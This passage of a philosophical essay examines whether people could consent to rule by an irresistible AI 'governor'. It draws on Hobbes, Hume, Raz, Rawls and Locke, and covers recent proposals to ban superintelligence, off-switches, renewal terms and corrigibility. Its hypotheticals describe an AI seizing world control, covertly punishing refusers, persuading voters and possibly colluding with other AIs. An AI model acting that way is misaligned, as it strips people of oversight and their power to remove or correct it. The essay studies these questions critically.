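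However, Hobbes's captive promised not to run away or attack his master in return for losing his chains. The governor doesn't need such a promise, because its subjects couldn't escape or harm it if they tried. It lets them walk about as a warden might let prisoners walk about an island with no boats. Hobbes would probably say that they still have the liberty of their bodies, but they have it without the trust that was supposed to separate a subject from a captive.

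It is also doubtful whether the submission Hobbes describes is consent at all. He writes in chapter 20 that a baby owes obedience to whoever feeds it, even a stranger who finds it abandoned, because "every man is supposed to promise obedience" to anyone with the power to save or destroy him. A baby can't promise anything, so Hobbes seems to be crediting people with a promise because someone else has power over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consent may not be the key to his theory, and that he really believed people must obey anyone who can maintain order.

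In chapter 21 of Leviathan, Hobbes says that subjects owe obedience only as long as their ruler can protect them. If an AI ruler lost the power to keep a city safe, the people there could look for another protector. But Hobbes offers them no protection against the ruler itself. In chapter 20 he argues that anyone who wants to limit a sovereign's power has to submit to a greater power that can limit it. For people ruled by a superintelligence, that might mean submitting to a stronger one.

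### A ruler nobody can resist

Hobbes's conquerors still need a promise, even if only a tacit one. In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he describes a ruler who would not need one. Hobbes argues that God has a right to rule because God's power is irresistible, not because God created people and they ought to be grateful. He notes that when Job complains of having suffered without sinning, God answers by pointing to his own power and doesn't accuse Job of anything.

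Hobbes adds that a man with irresistible power could have ruled everyone in the same way. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Everyone has what he calls the right of nature, which is the liberty to use one's own power however one thinks best in order to stay alive.
2. Without a government, anything might help a person stay alive, so everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
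3. Nobody can make use of the right to rule, because people are too nearly equal. As Hobbes observes in chapter 13, even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining forces with others.
4. People are therefore safer if they all give up this right and set up a ruler by agreement.
5. Someone whom nobody could resist would have no reason to give it up, and so would keep it.

The last step follows from Hobbes's view of consent. In chapter 14 he explains that giving up a right doesn't give anyone else a new one. Everyone else already had a right to everything, and they now face one less obstacle. So people who consent to a ruler are only agreeing not to obstruct him, and a ruler whom nobody can obstruct doesn't need that agreement.

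A defender of the governor could accept every step and claim the same right for it. Critics might reply that Hobbes gives the right of nature to human beings so that they can stay alive, and that an AI may not have a life to preserve. This reply is not very satisfying, because it gives them no objection to a human being who had the governor's powers.

A better reply is that even if the argument gives the governor a right to rule, it doesn't show that anyone has a duty to obey. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that a right is a liberty to do something or not, and that liberty and obligation are opposites. If two people see a coin in the street, each is free to pick it up, and neither has a duty to leave it for the other. Similarly, the governor could be free to rule people who were equally free to resist it. They would be like the captive in chains, who does nothing wrong if he escapes.

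Hobbes doesn't draw this conclusion. He calls God's right to rule "the same right" that other sovereigns get from an agreement. But people who make an agreement have a duty to obey because they promised to, and in chapter 31 Hobbes gives no separate argument for a duty without a promise. In chapter 21 he writes that there is "no obligation on any man, which ariseth not from some act of his own". If so, irresistible power might excuse the governor for ruling, but it would not give anyone a duty to obey.

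### Rousseau on force and right

The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that force cannot create a right. Someone who gives in to force acts from necessity, or at best from prudence. If a robber with a pistol stops you, you have to give him your purse, but you would have no duty to hand it over if you could keep it.

Rousseau also argues that a right based on strength would pass to anyone who became stronger, and that people could rightly disobey as soon as they could do so without being punished. He concludes that the word "right" adds nothing to "force" here.

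This second argument is weaker against the governor than against a king. Rousseau begins by saying that the strongest man is "never strong enough to be always the master", but the governor is strong enough, so its supposed right would not keep changing hands. The argument still works wherever the governor's control fails. Suppose one of the 2% who disobey (an invented figure) listens to a banned radio in a cellar that the governor's sensors don't reach. If the governor's right to be obeyed is nothing but its power, it has no such right in that cellar, and the listener does nothing wrong.

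Hobbes and Rousseau may disagree less than they appear to. When Hobbes says that irresistible power gives a right to rule, he may mean only that the powerful are free to rule. Rousseau asks what could give everyone else a duty to obey. One can therefore agree with Hobbes that nothing forbids the AI to rule and with Rousseau that nobody owes it obedience.

Hobbes and Rousseau disagree about whether a prisoner is bound by his promise to pay a ransom. Hobbes thinks he is, because he gets his life in exchange. Rousseau replies that nobody has a right to kill an enemy who has laid down his arms, so the victor is trading something that wasn't his. Even after the bargain, he thinks, a conquered people owe nothing "except to obey" as far as the victor can compel them, because the two sides are still at war. The AI governor would be making the same kind of trade if it took power stations from other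 people and then offered electricity in return for obedience.

Rousseau also thought that peace was not enough to justify submitting to a ruler. Prisoners in a dungeon live in peace, he wrote, and so did the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave while they waited to be eaten.

### Why the first rulers had to ask

Hume, like Hobbes, thought that people's near equality was important in explaining how government began. In paragraph 4 of *Of the Original Contract*, he argues that the first rulers must have had people's consent because they had no other way to get obedience. People are nearly equal in bodily strength, and even in mental powers until education separates them. One man's strength and courage could never subdue a multitude. Fleets and armies came later, and a ruler can command them only because he already has authority.

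Even a usurper depends on other people. In paragraph 9 Hume describes one who rules a population a hundred times larger than his own party. The men who carry out his orders may all want him to fall, and he survives only because none of them knows what the others intend.

Hume's explanation of why early rulers needed consent doesn't apply to the governor, which is far stronger and more intelligent than its subjects and doesn't need soldiers who might secretly want it gone. A defender might conclude that consent was only ever an arrangement among equals, and that it stops mattering once one party is strong enough to do without it.

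Hume didn't draw that conclusion. In paragraph 4 he explains why rulers once had to get consent, not why they ought to, and he still calls consent the best foundation a government could have. In ordinary life, being stronger than someone doesn't excuse us from asking for their consent. A man could easily take the purse of a woman who can't move her arms, but he needs her permission as much as he would need a boxer's.

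Hobbes could answer that the man does wrong only because there are laws against theft, which people of roughly equal strength agreed to for their own safety. Without such laws, the man would be free to take the purse. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has reason to reject the claim that everyone naturally has a right to everything, on which the argument from irresistible power depends. Without that claim, the loss of equality lets the governor rule without asking for consent but doesn't give it the right to do so.

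### What a ruler could have besides consent

Other theories try to explain the duty to obey without appealing to force or a promise. They would support different conclusions. The most ambitious is that the governor has a right to rule, so people owe their obedience to the governor itself. A more modest conclusion is that people have a duty to obey, but owe it to each other or to nobody in particular. The weakest is that people have only a reason not to disrupt what the governor is doing.

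A ruler can be justified in using force on people who have no duty to obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army that occupies a country because this is the only way to stop a third country's aggression. The occupation may be morally justified, yet the inhabitants may also be justified in trying to escape its control. So even if the governor's defenders showed that its use of force prevented something terrible, they would not yet have shown that people ought to obey it.

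### Society's need for government

In his own account of the duty to obey, Hume asks a question about tacit promises. If people have to obey their government because they tacitly promised to, why do they have to keep promises? He answers that people couldn't trade or deal with one another if nobody kept their word. They also couldn't live together without laws and judges. He concludes in paragraphs 36 and 37 that this need directly explains why people should obey the government, so the explanation doesn't need a promise.

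This is a good argument against making consent the only source of political duties, but on its own it shows only that people need some government. Hume treats the choice of ruler as a separate question, and answers it mainly by looking at who has been in power and for how long. He thinks a family that has ruled for many ages has a good title even if its ancestors seized the throne. He compares this to owning land, since almost any estate rests on fraud or injustice if we trace its history back far enough.

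Ten years is a short time for a government to gain authority through long rule. Hume remarks in paragraph 31 that the House of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years while its rivals' supporters seemed to multiply daily. But he also writes in paragraph 45 that merely being in power now has "considerable authority", because revolutions are so disorderly. The AI governor's defenders could therefore argue that if removing it would leave billions of people without food or electricity, people have a strong reason not to try, however it came to power.

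A duty to obey is harder to derive from this. Hume thought that a government's authority "must soon fall into contempt" unless people obeyed it exactly. That may be true of a king with a few thousand soldiers, who relies on most people to obey without being watched. But the harder a ruler is to resist, the less society depends on people believing that they ought to obey it. The governor would be just as strong tomorrow if a million people stopped filing their travel plans.

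Most people would still need to obey some of its rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. But even for these rules, usefulness is an unreliable basis for a duty. The encyclopedia gives the example of a debt. If you should always do whatever is most useful, and your money would do more good at a charity, it seems you should donate it and leave your creditor unpaid. Likewise, it would seem that people should break the governor's laws whenever that would do more good. On Hume's account, people have a strong reason not to cause chaos and a duty to keep the rules that order depends on, but the governor doesn't clearly have a right to rule.

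### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz did not think authority had to rest on consent. On his "service conception", the job of an authority is to help people do what they already have reason to do. It has authority over a person on some matter if she will act on those reasons better by following its instructions than by deciding for herself.

Suppose the governor issues rules about insulin doses. The teacher already has good reason to take the right dose. If she gets it right more often by following the rules than by relying on her own judgement, she ought to follow them, even on a morning when she feels she needs more. She shouldn't weigh the rule against her feeling, because the rule is meant to replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of duty preemptive and compares it to a promise. If you have agreed to help a friend, you don't keep weighing that against more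 enjoyable ways to spend the afternoon.

Raz's theory suits a superintelligence very well, perhaps better than it suits any human government, because the AI might know far more than anyone else about drug safety, flood defences and air traffic. The theory could even explain how someone might have a duty to file a travel plan that she thought was pointless. If the plans prevented accidents, and people were bad at judging which ones mattered, she would do better to file hers every Monday than to decide each week whether to bother.

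But the authority it gives varies by person and subject. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be under the government's authority on the safety of drugs, because she could judge for herself. He also excluded matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Whom to marry is one example. If who governs is another such matter, the AI could have authority over insulin doses and air traffic but not over whether it should be in charge.

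The main objection is that giving better advice than anyone else doesn't entitle the governor to give orders. Estlund called the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. Some critics also doubt that an order can exclude other reasons, since those reasons might together outweigh it. Raz's supporters can answer that an authority often gets large numbers of people to act together, which an adviser can't do. This is a fair answer for orders about air traffic, but a weaker one for orders about how someone should live.

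Raz's theory also requires people to know that an authority's instructions help them, which is hard when the governor controls most of the evidence. Where they can know this, the theory supports a duty to follow the governor's instructions on particular matters, though they may owe that duty to someone other than the governor. For example, drivers owe it to pedestrians to keep to a well-judged speed limit.

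### Fair play

According to the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out in 1955, people who benefit from a shared effort should do their part in it. Suppose that during a drought the governor limits every household in a valley to a hundred litres of water a day. Most people keep to the limit, and the reservoir lasts. A man who secretly waters his lawn is taking advantage of neighbours whose gardens have died. He owes it to them to stop, even if he never agreed to the limit and thinks the governor had no right to set it.

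The principle applies only if other people are giving something up. In much of the governor's world they aren't, because machines generate the electricity and grow the food. A woman who uses the electricity but refuses to file a travel plan isn't benefiting from anyone's sacrifice. This is another way the governor's power weakens the case for obeying it. A human government can argue that it runs on its citizens' taxes and labour, so those who don't contribute leave more for the rest to do.

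Nozick objected that people can't create duties for others just by giving them things. He imagined that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns to spend a day entertaining everyone with it. He thought you wouldn't have to give up a day when your turn came, even if you had sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. Klosko, who defends fair play, replies that some benefits, such as defence and public order, are different because everyone needs them whatever else they want.

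That reply works for the reservoir, since nobody can do without water. It would mean that the governor's subjects owe it to each other to keep certain rules, but it wouldn't give the governor a right to rule, because the governor isn't one of the people making sacrifices.

### The duty to support just institutions

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that most citizens of a reasonably just society have no general obligation to obey its laws, because they have done nothing to take one on. But he held that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have accepted benefits or made promises, and that this duty usually requires them to obey.

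Immanuel Kant had earlier defended a similar view, that people who can't avoid living side by side have a duty to leave the state of nature and live together under law. He treated the original contract as an idea for judging whether a state is legitimate, not as something people had once agreed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also seems to have thought that subjects may complain about an unjust ruler but not resist him.

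A well-known difficulty for this approach is explaining why people should support their own country's institutions in particular. If Chile's are just as good as Norway's, it isn't clear why a Norwegian should obey Norway's laws. This difficulty doesn't arise for the governor, because its institutions are the only ones there are, so in this respect the theory fits the governor better than it fits any existing state.

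The governor's rule may not count as just, even if it distributes food and medicine very fairly, because Rawls thought that justice also requires equal political liberties, including a share in making the laws. Kant wrote that the only rightful constitution is one in which law "depends on no particular person", but under the governor all law depends on a single ruler. Rawls's natural duty also requires people to help bring about just institutions where they don't yet exist, if this isn't too great a burden. The same theory could therefore require people both to support the governor's hospitals and to press for an end to its rule.

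If the governor shared power and accepted limits on it, people might have a duty to obey, and its claim to a right to rule would be much stronger. As things are, people have a reason not to disrupt the just parts of its rule.

### When it would be wrong to refuse

The theory that comes closest to consent is normative consent, which Estlund proposed in *Democratic Authority* (2008). We already accept that consent sometimes has no effect, for instance when it is given at gunpoint. Estlund suggested that refusing consent can also have no effect. On his view, if it would be wrong for a person to refuse someone's authority, she is under that authority just as if she had accepted it.

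In Estlund's example, an aeroplane has crashed and a flight attendant starts telling the uninjured passengers how to help the others. One of these passengers says he won't take orders from her. Estlund thinks he is wrong to refuse, and that she has authority over him despite his refusal.

The governor could be in the flight attendant's position after an earthquake. If it alone knew where the survivors were and told a man with a truck where to drive, he might well be wrong to refuse. But it doesn't follow that he would be wrong to refuse its rule for the rest of his life, any more than the passenger has to obey the flight attendant once he gets home. It would also matter that nobody else could direct the rescue because the governor had taken over the world's emergency services, since the flight attendant didn't cause the plane crash.

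One objection is that wrongly refusing to give someone something usually doesn't entitle them to it. It may be mean not to lend your brother your spare bicycle, but he still has no right to take it. Another is that the passenger may have a duty to help simply because people are bleeding, whoever is giving the instructions. Estlund's supporters can reply that forty people who each help in their own way may do more harm than good, so somebody has to be in charge. This makes the example convincing for emergencies, but less so for a ruler whose orders range from travel plans to taxes.

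Estlund's theory could in principle give the AI governor a real right to command, but only where it would be wrong to refuse consent. Estlund himself would probably not support this conclusion, because he used normative consent to defend democracy and argued that political power needs a justification no reasonable point of view would reject. He thought claims to rule by superior wisdom would fail that test.

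### Obeying without consenting

The table compares these duties with one that comes from consent. It assumes in each case that the argument works.

| Source of the duty | To whom people would owe it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The governor | The terms run out, or the governor releases them |
| Society's need for government | Society at large | Another government could take over without chaos |
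| Raz's service conception | Often the people whom the order protects | They could do as well by using their own judgement |
| Fair play | Others who keep the rule | The others stop keeping it, or it stops doing any good |
| Support for just institutions | Everyone | The institutions stop being just |
| Estlund's normative consent | The governor | Refusing is no longer wrong |

All of these theories except consent would apply even to someone who had publicly refused the governor's authority. If society needs judges, it needs them whatever she said. So her obedience can't be what created the duty, and it shouldn't be taken as a sign that she agreed to anything.

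The word "consent" in Estlund's theory can obscure the fact that the theory binds people who have not consented. The passenger in his plane crash example refused to consent, and Estlund argues that the refusal made no difference to whether he was bound. Kant's original contract is not an actual agreement either, since nobody ever made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

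Only Hobbes treats living under a ruler as a promise to obey, and he can do so because he thinks such a promise binds people even if they are frightened or have no alternative. Someone who shares that view can say that the AI's subjects have consented, but she should then be willing to say the same about people living under any conqueror who protects them.

The invented figure of 98% obedience could still be relevant to some of these arguments. Fair play, for example, depends on other people keeping the rules. Suppose a woman in the valley announces that she rejects the governor's authority, then keeps to a hundred litres of water a day because her neighbours do. She is one of the 98%, and she may be doing what she ought to do, but she has told everyone that she doesn't consent.

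## What would have to change for consent to be possible

The woman in the valley who rejects the governor's authority might one day want to accept it. If she did, nobody could tell her acceptance from surrender, because she can't safely go on refusing. Five changes might help: asking for people's consent before an AI becomes too powerful to resist, leaving some territory outside its rule, letting people refuse without penalty, giving humans the power to remove it, and limiting its rule to a fixed term that people can renew. It is too late for the governor to ask beforehand, though people in 2026 could still make that change.

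### Asking before the AI becomes irresistible

Suppose a company has built an AI that could run the world but controls nothing yet, and every adult receives a form asking whether to put it in charge. This vote would meet most of the tests that the governor fails. People would know that saying yes counted as consent, and they could refuse without leaving home or losing anything, because their lives would go on as before.

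Even explicit consent binds only the person who gives it. Suppose 80% of people agreed. It would be hard to switch on an irresistible AI for them alone, so the company would need everyone's agreement or a way to exempt those who refused from its rule.

The vote could also come too late. If power stations and hospitals already ran on the AI, people might vote yes only to keep them running. Or the company might intend to launch it whatever the result. Voters could test this by asking beforehand what would happen after a no. If the company had no plan for stopping, or had already sold services that depended on the launch, the vote would not decide whether the AI launched.

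The AI might also campaign for itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of AI persuasion had faded five to ten months later, but an AI that campaigned in the final week would only need voters to stay persuaded until polling day. Holding a second vote a year later, before handing over any power, would show how much of the majority had been temporary.

### What people have asked for since 2025

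The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), complains that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent.

The best-known demand for public agreement is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, dates to October 2025. The institute is a think tank that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI. Signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until two conditions hold:

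- There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
- There is "strong public buy-in".

The statement doesn't define strong buy-in or specify which public has to give it, how to measure it, or who decides whether it is strong enough. If 80% approval in a poll were enough, the standard would resemble the evidence the governor's defenders offer, but the poll would be much better evidence because people could still say no.

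People who support building a superintelligence also haven't agreed to let it rule them. Someone might want one to look for a cure for dementia but not to make laws. The first condition requires that developers can build it "controllably", so meeting both conditions would not authorise anything like the governor, which nobody controls.

Hardin (2026) announced the statement in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* and also reported a poll of Americans. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said AI developers hadn't asked humanity whether their work was acceptable, and added, "We did." But the institute had asked only a sample of people in one country.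 Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This doesn't follow from the 5% figure, since people who don't support the status quo may be undecided.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), produced at a meeting in New Orleans that January, repeats both conditions and adds some that bear more directly on rule by AI. Under the declaration, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", powerful systems need an off-switch, and decisions about AI's role in transforming society require democratic support. Developers must not irreversibly limit people's control over their future. This principle would count against a permanent ruler even if a majority had voted for it.

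One proposed way to ask people is a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study and discuss a question before deciding. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, call for a worldwide assembly that would set the pace of AI development independently of AI companies and national governments. Its members could give a better-informed answer than people in a poll. But they couldn't consent for anyone who hadn't authorised them to, so the assembly might make a decision fairer even though not everybody had agreed to it.

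Some legislators want a ban with no such condition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the American bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence. A British bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 would also ban it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. An AI like the governor would fit that definition even if it ruled kindly. These bills are meant to prevent such a ruler from existing without finding out whether people would accept one.

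### Whether a vote binds people born later

Even a unanimous vote would soon be out of date. If everyone lived for exactly eighty years, births were steady, and every person aged eighteen or over voted yes, about 78% of the population would have consented on polling day. Ten years later, people who had voted would make up 65% of the population, and after thirty years 40%. After sixty-two years, the AI would rule only people who had never voted.

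Hume argues in paragraph 28 of his essay that if one generation died all at once and another replaced it, as with silkworms and butterflies, the newcomers could choose their own form of government by general consent. But people are born and die every hour, so a whole new generation can never choose together. Hume concludes that the young have to follow the established constitution for the sake of stability. Stability might be a reason for them to obey, but it doesn't show that they have consented. In paragraph 8 he points out that basing today's governments on an ancient contract would require fathers to bind their children "even to the most remote generations", which supporters of republican government would never accept.

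Locke thought that parents couldn't consent to a government on their children's behalf. Parents do agree to some things for their children, such as operations and schooling, but they have to act for the child's good, and their power ends when the child grows up. On that basis, parents might let an AI teach their daughter until she is eighteen, but they couldn't make her its subject for life.

A vote held before the AI takes power can't replace the other changes, because it leaves out people who are too young to vote. They could decide for themselves when they come of age, but by then the AI might already be in charge, and their answer would count as consent only if they could still refuse.

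### A territory outside its rule

A settlement that the governor didn't rule would give people the exit that Hume's sleeping passenger lacked, provided that they could live acceptably there. Beran proposed a smaller version, a dissenters' territory inside an ordinary state. If people could move freely and knew that staying meant consent, their staying would be some evidence of whom they wanted to rule them.

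Suppose the AI gives up control of an island with room for a million people. That is enough if no more than a million want to leave its rule. If fifty million apply, most of them are still trapped, and others may not have applied because the queue was so long. The number of applicants is therefore a better test of whether people can leave than the number living on the island, as long as applying is safe.

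The settlement also has to be able to survive without the governor. If its insulin arrives on the governor's ships, a diabetic who moves there remains as dependent as before. The islanders could test their independence by going without the ships for a few months. They might also learn whether the governor still claimed to rule them by defying it, for example by sheltering a woman it wanted to arrest. Hume's prince claimed the settlers in an uninhabited region as his subjects, but he might still have left them alone for years if they had never given him trouble.

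### A right to stay and refuse

A right to refuse without penalty would give people a reasonable alternative to signing the governor's declaration, which would remove the main objection under the law of duress. It would also meet Simmons's condition that objecting must not have extremely harmful consequences.

Refusing consent has to change what a person is required to do, however. The governor would have to let refusers ignore orders that are binding only because of its authority, such as an order to file travel plans. If they had to file the plans like everyone else, refusing would change little more than how their answer was recorded. Klosko raised this difficulty about Walzer's resident aliens. Refusers would still have a duty not to assault anyone, since that duty doesn't depend on the governor.

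The AI could easily punish people who refuse consent in ways that are hard to notice. A teacher who refused might get her insulin a day late, or always come second when she applied for a flat. One late delivery proves nothing, but if a thousand refusers wait four days on average and a thousand similar people who signed wait one, refusing puts people at a disadvantage. Someone other than the AI would have to collect the figures, perhaps pharmacists recording deliveries on paper.

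A secret ballot, which protects voters in ordinary elections, wouldn't work well here. If the AI didn't know who had refused its rule, it couldn't punish them, but it also couldn't exempt them from its orders. People who want to live outside its authority would have to identify themselves to it.

### A human power of removal

If people could shut the governor down or replace it, they would no longer be subject to the unchecked power that Pettit calls domination. They could also enforce the other freedoms, since they could remove a governor that punished people for refusing consent.

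Rost argues that a formal override mechanism isn't enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. An off-switch might depend on computers that the governor controls. Or the switch might work, but people couldn't remove the governor without losing their water supply because nobody else remembers how to run it.

People could test an off-switch before they need it, as hospitals test their emergency generators. They could turn the governor off in one region for a month and see whether engineers could keep the lights on and trucks still delivered food. If the engineers needed the governor's help after two days, people would know that they didn't yet have a real power to remove it.

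But one woman can't remove the governor by herself, so she would still need a safe way to refuse or leave.

### A fixed term with renewal

A fixed term for an AI's rule would stop a single decision from binding people indefinitely, and those who had come of age since the last vote could take part in the next. The Roman republic sometimes gave one man emergency powers, but for no more than six months. Rost retells the story of Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BCE, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once.

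One modern proposal for AI includes regular renewal, though it does not concern an AI ruler. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests that a council of a hundred randomly chosen Americans select three "constitutions", documents that set out how AI models should behave. The choices would last two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace them. A company could ignore the constitutions, but would lose access to federal contracts that required them. The government could therefore put outside pressure on companies, but nobody could do the same to the AI ruler considered here.

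Renewal also has to come when people are free of pressure. In The Atlantic Baron, the tanker's owners could affirm the new price only after they had the ship. Similarly, if the governor kept control of food and energy during the renewal vote, people might vote for it out of fear of what it would do if it lost. It would be better for human institutions to take over at the end of each term and run things for a year before the vote. People could then compare human rule with the governor's and choose between them without needing the governor's permission.

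The rules should also settle what happens if nobody acts. If the governor stays in office until people agree to remove it, any delay keeps it in power. If its authority instead ends automatically after a fixed term, people will find out when the term ends whether it really stops governing.

Cincinnatus stepped down in a society that could have resisted him. Rost points out that this society expected him to leave, and that a dictator who stayed on would have faced consequences. Even among humans, emergency powers have tended to grow and persist when such checks weakened.

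### Freedoms that the governor could take back

Suppose the AI governor publishes a charter that promises an island for people who want to leave, a right to refuse, an off-switch and a ten-year term. The charter doesn't promise a vote, and the governor has never held one. The governor is also as powerful as before, so it could revoke the charter at any time.

Locke discusses a similar promise in section 194 of the *Second Treatise of Government*. A conqueror grants one man a thousand acres for ever and leases another a thousand acres for life at a fixed rent. Locke asks whether the conqueror may later take the land back simply because he is a conqueror. If he may, the promises of powerful people are "but mockery and collusion", since anyone strong enough can cancel them. Locke thinks it would be ridiculous to give a man land for ever while keeping a right to take it away the next day.

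In section 194, Locke objects to rulers who claim a right to take back what they give. A charter that let the governor withdraw the off-switch whenever it liked would therefore be worthless. But the governor could give up the right to withdraw it, even if it kept the power to do so. Locke writes in section 195 that promises are so binding that "omnipotency itself can be tied by them". He thinks God's promises bind God even though nobody can enforce them. So the governor could also put itself under a real duty by promising, if an AI can have duties at all.

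The governor's defenders could argue from this that a self-imposed limit is enough for consent, and the following example gives them some support. A surgeon is alone with a patient at a polar base for the winter, and nobody could stop him from operating on her against her will. But if he would have accepted a refusal, and she agrees to the operation, her consent is valid. So consent to a particular act doesn't always require someone who can enforce a refusal.

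But the patient has good reasons to believe that the surgeon would accept a no. She knows how doctors normally behave, she may have talked to his former patients, and he will have to answer for his actions in spring. People under the governor know that it took over the world without asking, and most of what they learn about its character comes through communications it controls. If it would in fact respect their refusal, some of them might consent freely, but neither they nor anyone assessing their consent could be confident that it was free.

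Consenting to decades of rule also requires more than consenting to an operation. A surgeon has to respect the patient's choice once, but an AI governor that a woman accepts at thirty has to respect her choice again if she changes her mind at sixty. A self-imposed limit protects her only if the governor still wants to keep it then.

The governor could make its promise more credible by giving up some of its power. Ulysses did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders to untie him, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The governor might hand the power stations to human operators and let them build defences that it couldn't overcome. But once people can enforce the charter, the governor is no longer irresistible. They can then consent to its rule as they might to a human government's, but this wouldn't show that anyone could have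 consented when it was irresistible.

Rost finds the same problem in the idea of a "corrigible" superintelligence, meaning one that accepts correction or shutdown. It might accept limits because it shares the values behind them, but this assumes that its designers have already given it the right values. They might build it so that it couldn't escape the limits, but nobody has shown how to do that. Or it might be too weak to escape, in which case it isn't the kind of AI that raised the problem. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a capable AI would choose to accept limits because it saw the value of human trust. The governor could have come to that view, but people would still need evidence that it had. The most useful evidence would be that it had kept the charter even when doing so seriously set back its own plans, such as by shutting down when people told it to in the middle of a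 project it cared about.

### Rost's six tests

Rost examines an arrangement in which a superintelligence has authority only over a specified area, and humans can override it and must regularly renew its mandate. Even this arrangement has structural failures on four of Rost's six dimensions, meaning failures that come from the gap in ability between humans and the AI and would persist however people designed the arrangement.

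| Dimension | Main question | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people judge the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and control it? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it handle only what smaller-scale institutions can't? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
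| Institutional resilience | Can society cope if it fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |

Subsidiarity fails because the AI's area of authority would tend to grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first ones well, a crisis might push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries between areas are often unclear. Courts might help by policing those boundaries. Rost suggests that several AIs could make society more resilient by checking one another, so that it didn't depend on just one. But the people under them might be unable to tell whether the AIs were checking one another or cooperating.

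Rost considers the other two failures more serious because existing theories assume that people can roughly follow their rulers' reasoning. If people can't, it isn't clear what it would mean for a ruler to justify its decisions to them, or for them to control the ruler.

The legitimacy failure may matter less for consent than for the theories Rost uses. People can authorise decisions they couldn't follow, provided they understand the limits, as with the friend who trades with your savings. The failure of non-domination is harder to avoid, because those limits give people little protection if nobody can hold the AI to them.

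Rost's paper is one author's conceptual analysis, so its count of four failures isn't a measurement. Rost applies demanding standards that existing institutions don't fully meet either, and acknowledges that the categories are open to debate. If better tools let people follow the AI's reasoning, for instance, the problem of legitimacy would become a technical one.

### Whether free consent could authorise unlimited power

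Suppose that every change has worked, and a woman can safely leave, refuse or help vote the governor out. She signs a declaration that gives the governor unlimited power over her for life.

In section 23 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke argues that a person can't agree to become someone's slave or put himself under another's absolute, arbitrary power, because he doesn't have that power over his own life and can't give away more power than he has. Locke believed that human lives belong to God. People who don't share that belief would need another reason to say that such consent is invalid.

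Rawls denied that anyone could have an obligation to "autocratic and arbitrary forms of government". He compared unjust institutions to extortion and held that consent to them is void from the start, like a promise made under threat. The AI governor is an autocrat, so on his view even freely given consent would not oblige anyone to obey it.

van der Vossen (2021), in *Consent to Unjust Institutions*, thinks Rawls goes too far. Extorted promises fail because people don't make them voluntarily, not because the person who receives them is bad. If you freely promise to meet a villain for lunch, you ought to turn up. Someone whom an unjust government doesn't threaten could freely agree to obey it too.

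The legal philosopher Chaim Gans defends Rawls by pointing out that a promise to obey, unlike a promise to have lunch, lets the institution decide later what you have to do, and an unjust institution may abuse that power. Van der Vossen replies that promises of this kind usually have limits. If you promise to help a friend fix his car, you should hand him a wrench when he asks for one, but you needn't buy him an expensive new part.

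Van der Vossen also rejects a suggestion in Simmons's 1976 article on tacit consent that people can bind themselves to obey unjust governments, but have to weigh this duty against their duty to fight injustice. Van der Vossen imagines a government that taxes everyone one dollar to enrich its president. Each payment does so little harm that the duty to obey might outweigh it, and everyone would then have to support a large abuse of power.

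His other example is a bank robber, Andy, who promises half the loot to his accomplice Ben. Simmons's view would imply that Ben has some claim to the money, but that the bank's claim outweighs his. Van der Vossen thinks Ben has no claim at all, because the money was never Andy's to give.

He applies the same rule to governments. People can't transfer a right they don't have, and nobody has a right to commit injustice, so they can't give a government the right to command it. Their consent is still valid, but it covers only what they were entitled to do themselves. For example, someone who freely joins a fire brigade that also films its members kicking cats must obey orders to save people from fires, but not orders to kick cats.

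One objection is that armies and governments need people to obey some orders they think are unjust. Van der Vossen answers that an act that would normally be unjust may be permissible in unusual circumstances, and people can then consent to an order to do it. The limit applies to acts that are still wrong, all things considered.

On this view, the woman's declaration might bind her to file a travel plan every Monday, but it couldn't bind her to help the governor detain her neighbour for criticising the governor. It is less clear whether she could give the governor complete power over her own life. Van der Vossen leaves open whether there are rights nobody can give away, so his argument doesn't establish Locke's conclusion.

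Both would still limit what the governor gained from her signature. If it ordered her to detain her neighbour, she would have no duty to obey. But she and others could stop it from detaining him itself only if they had a working power to remove it.
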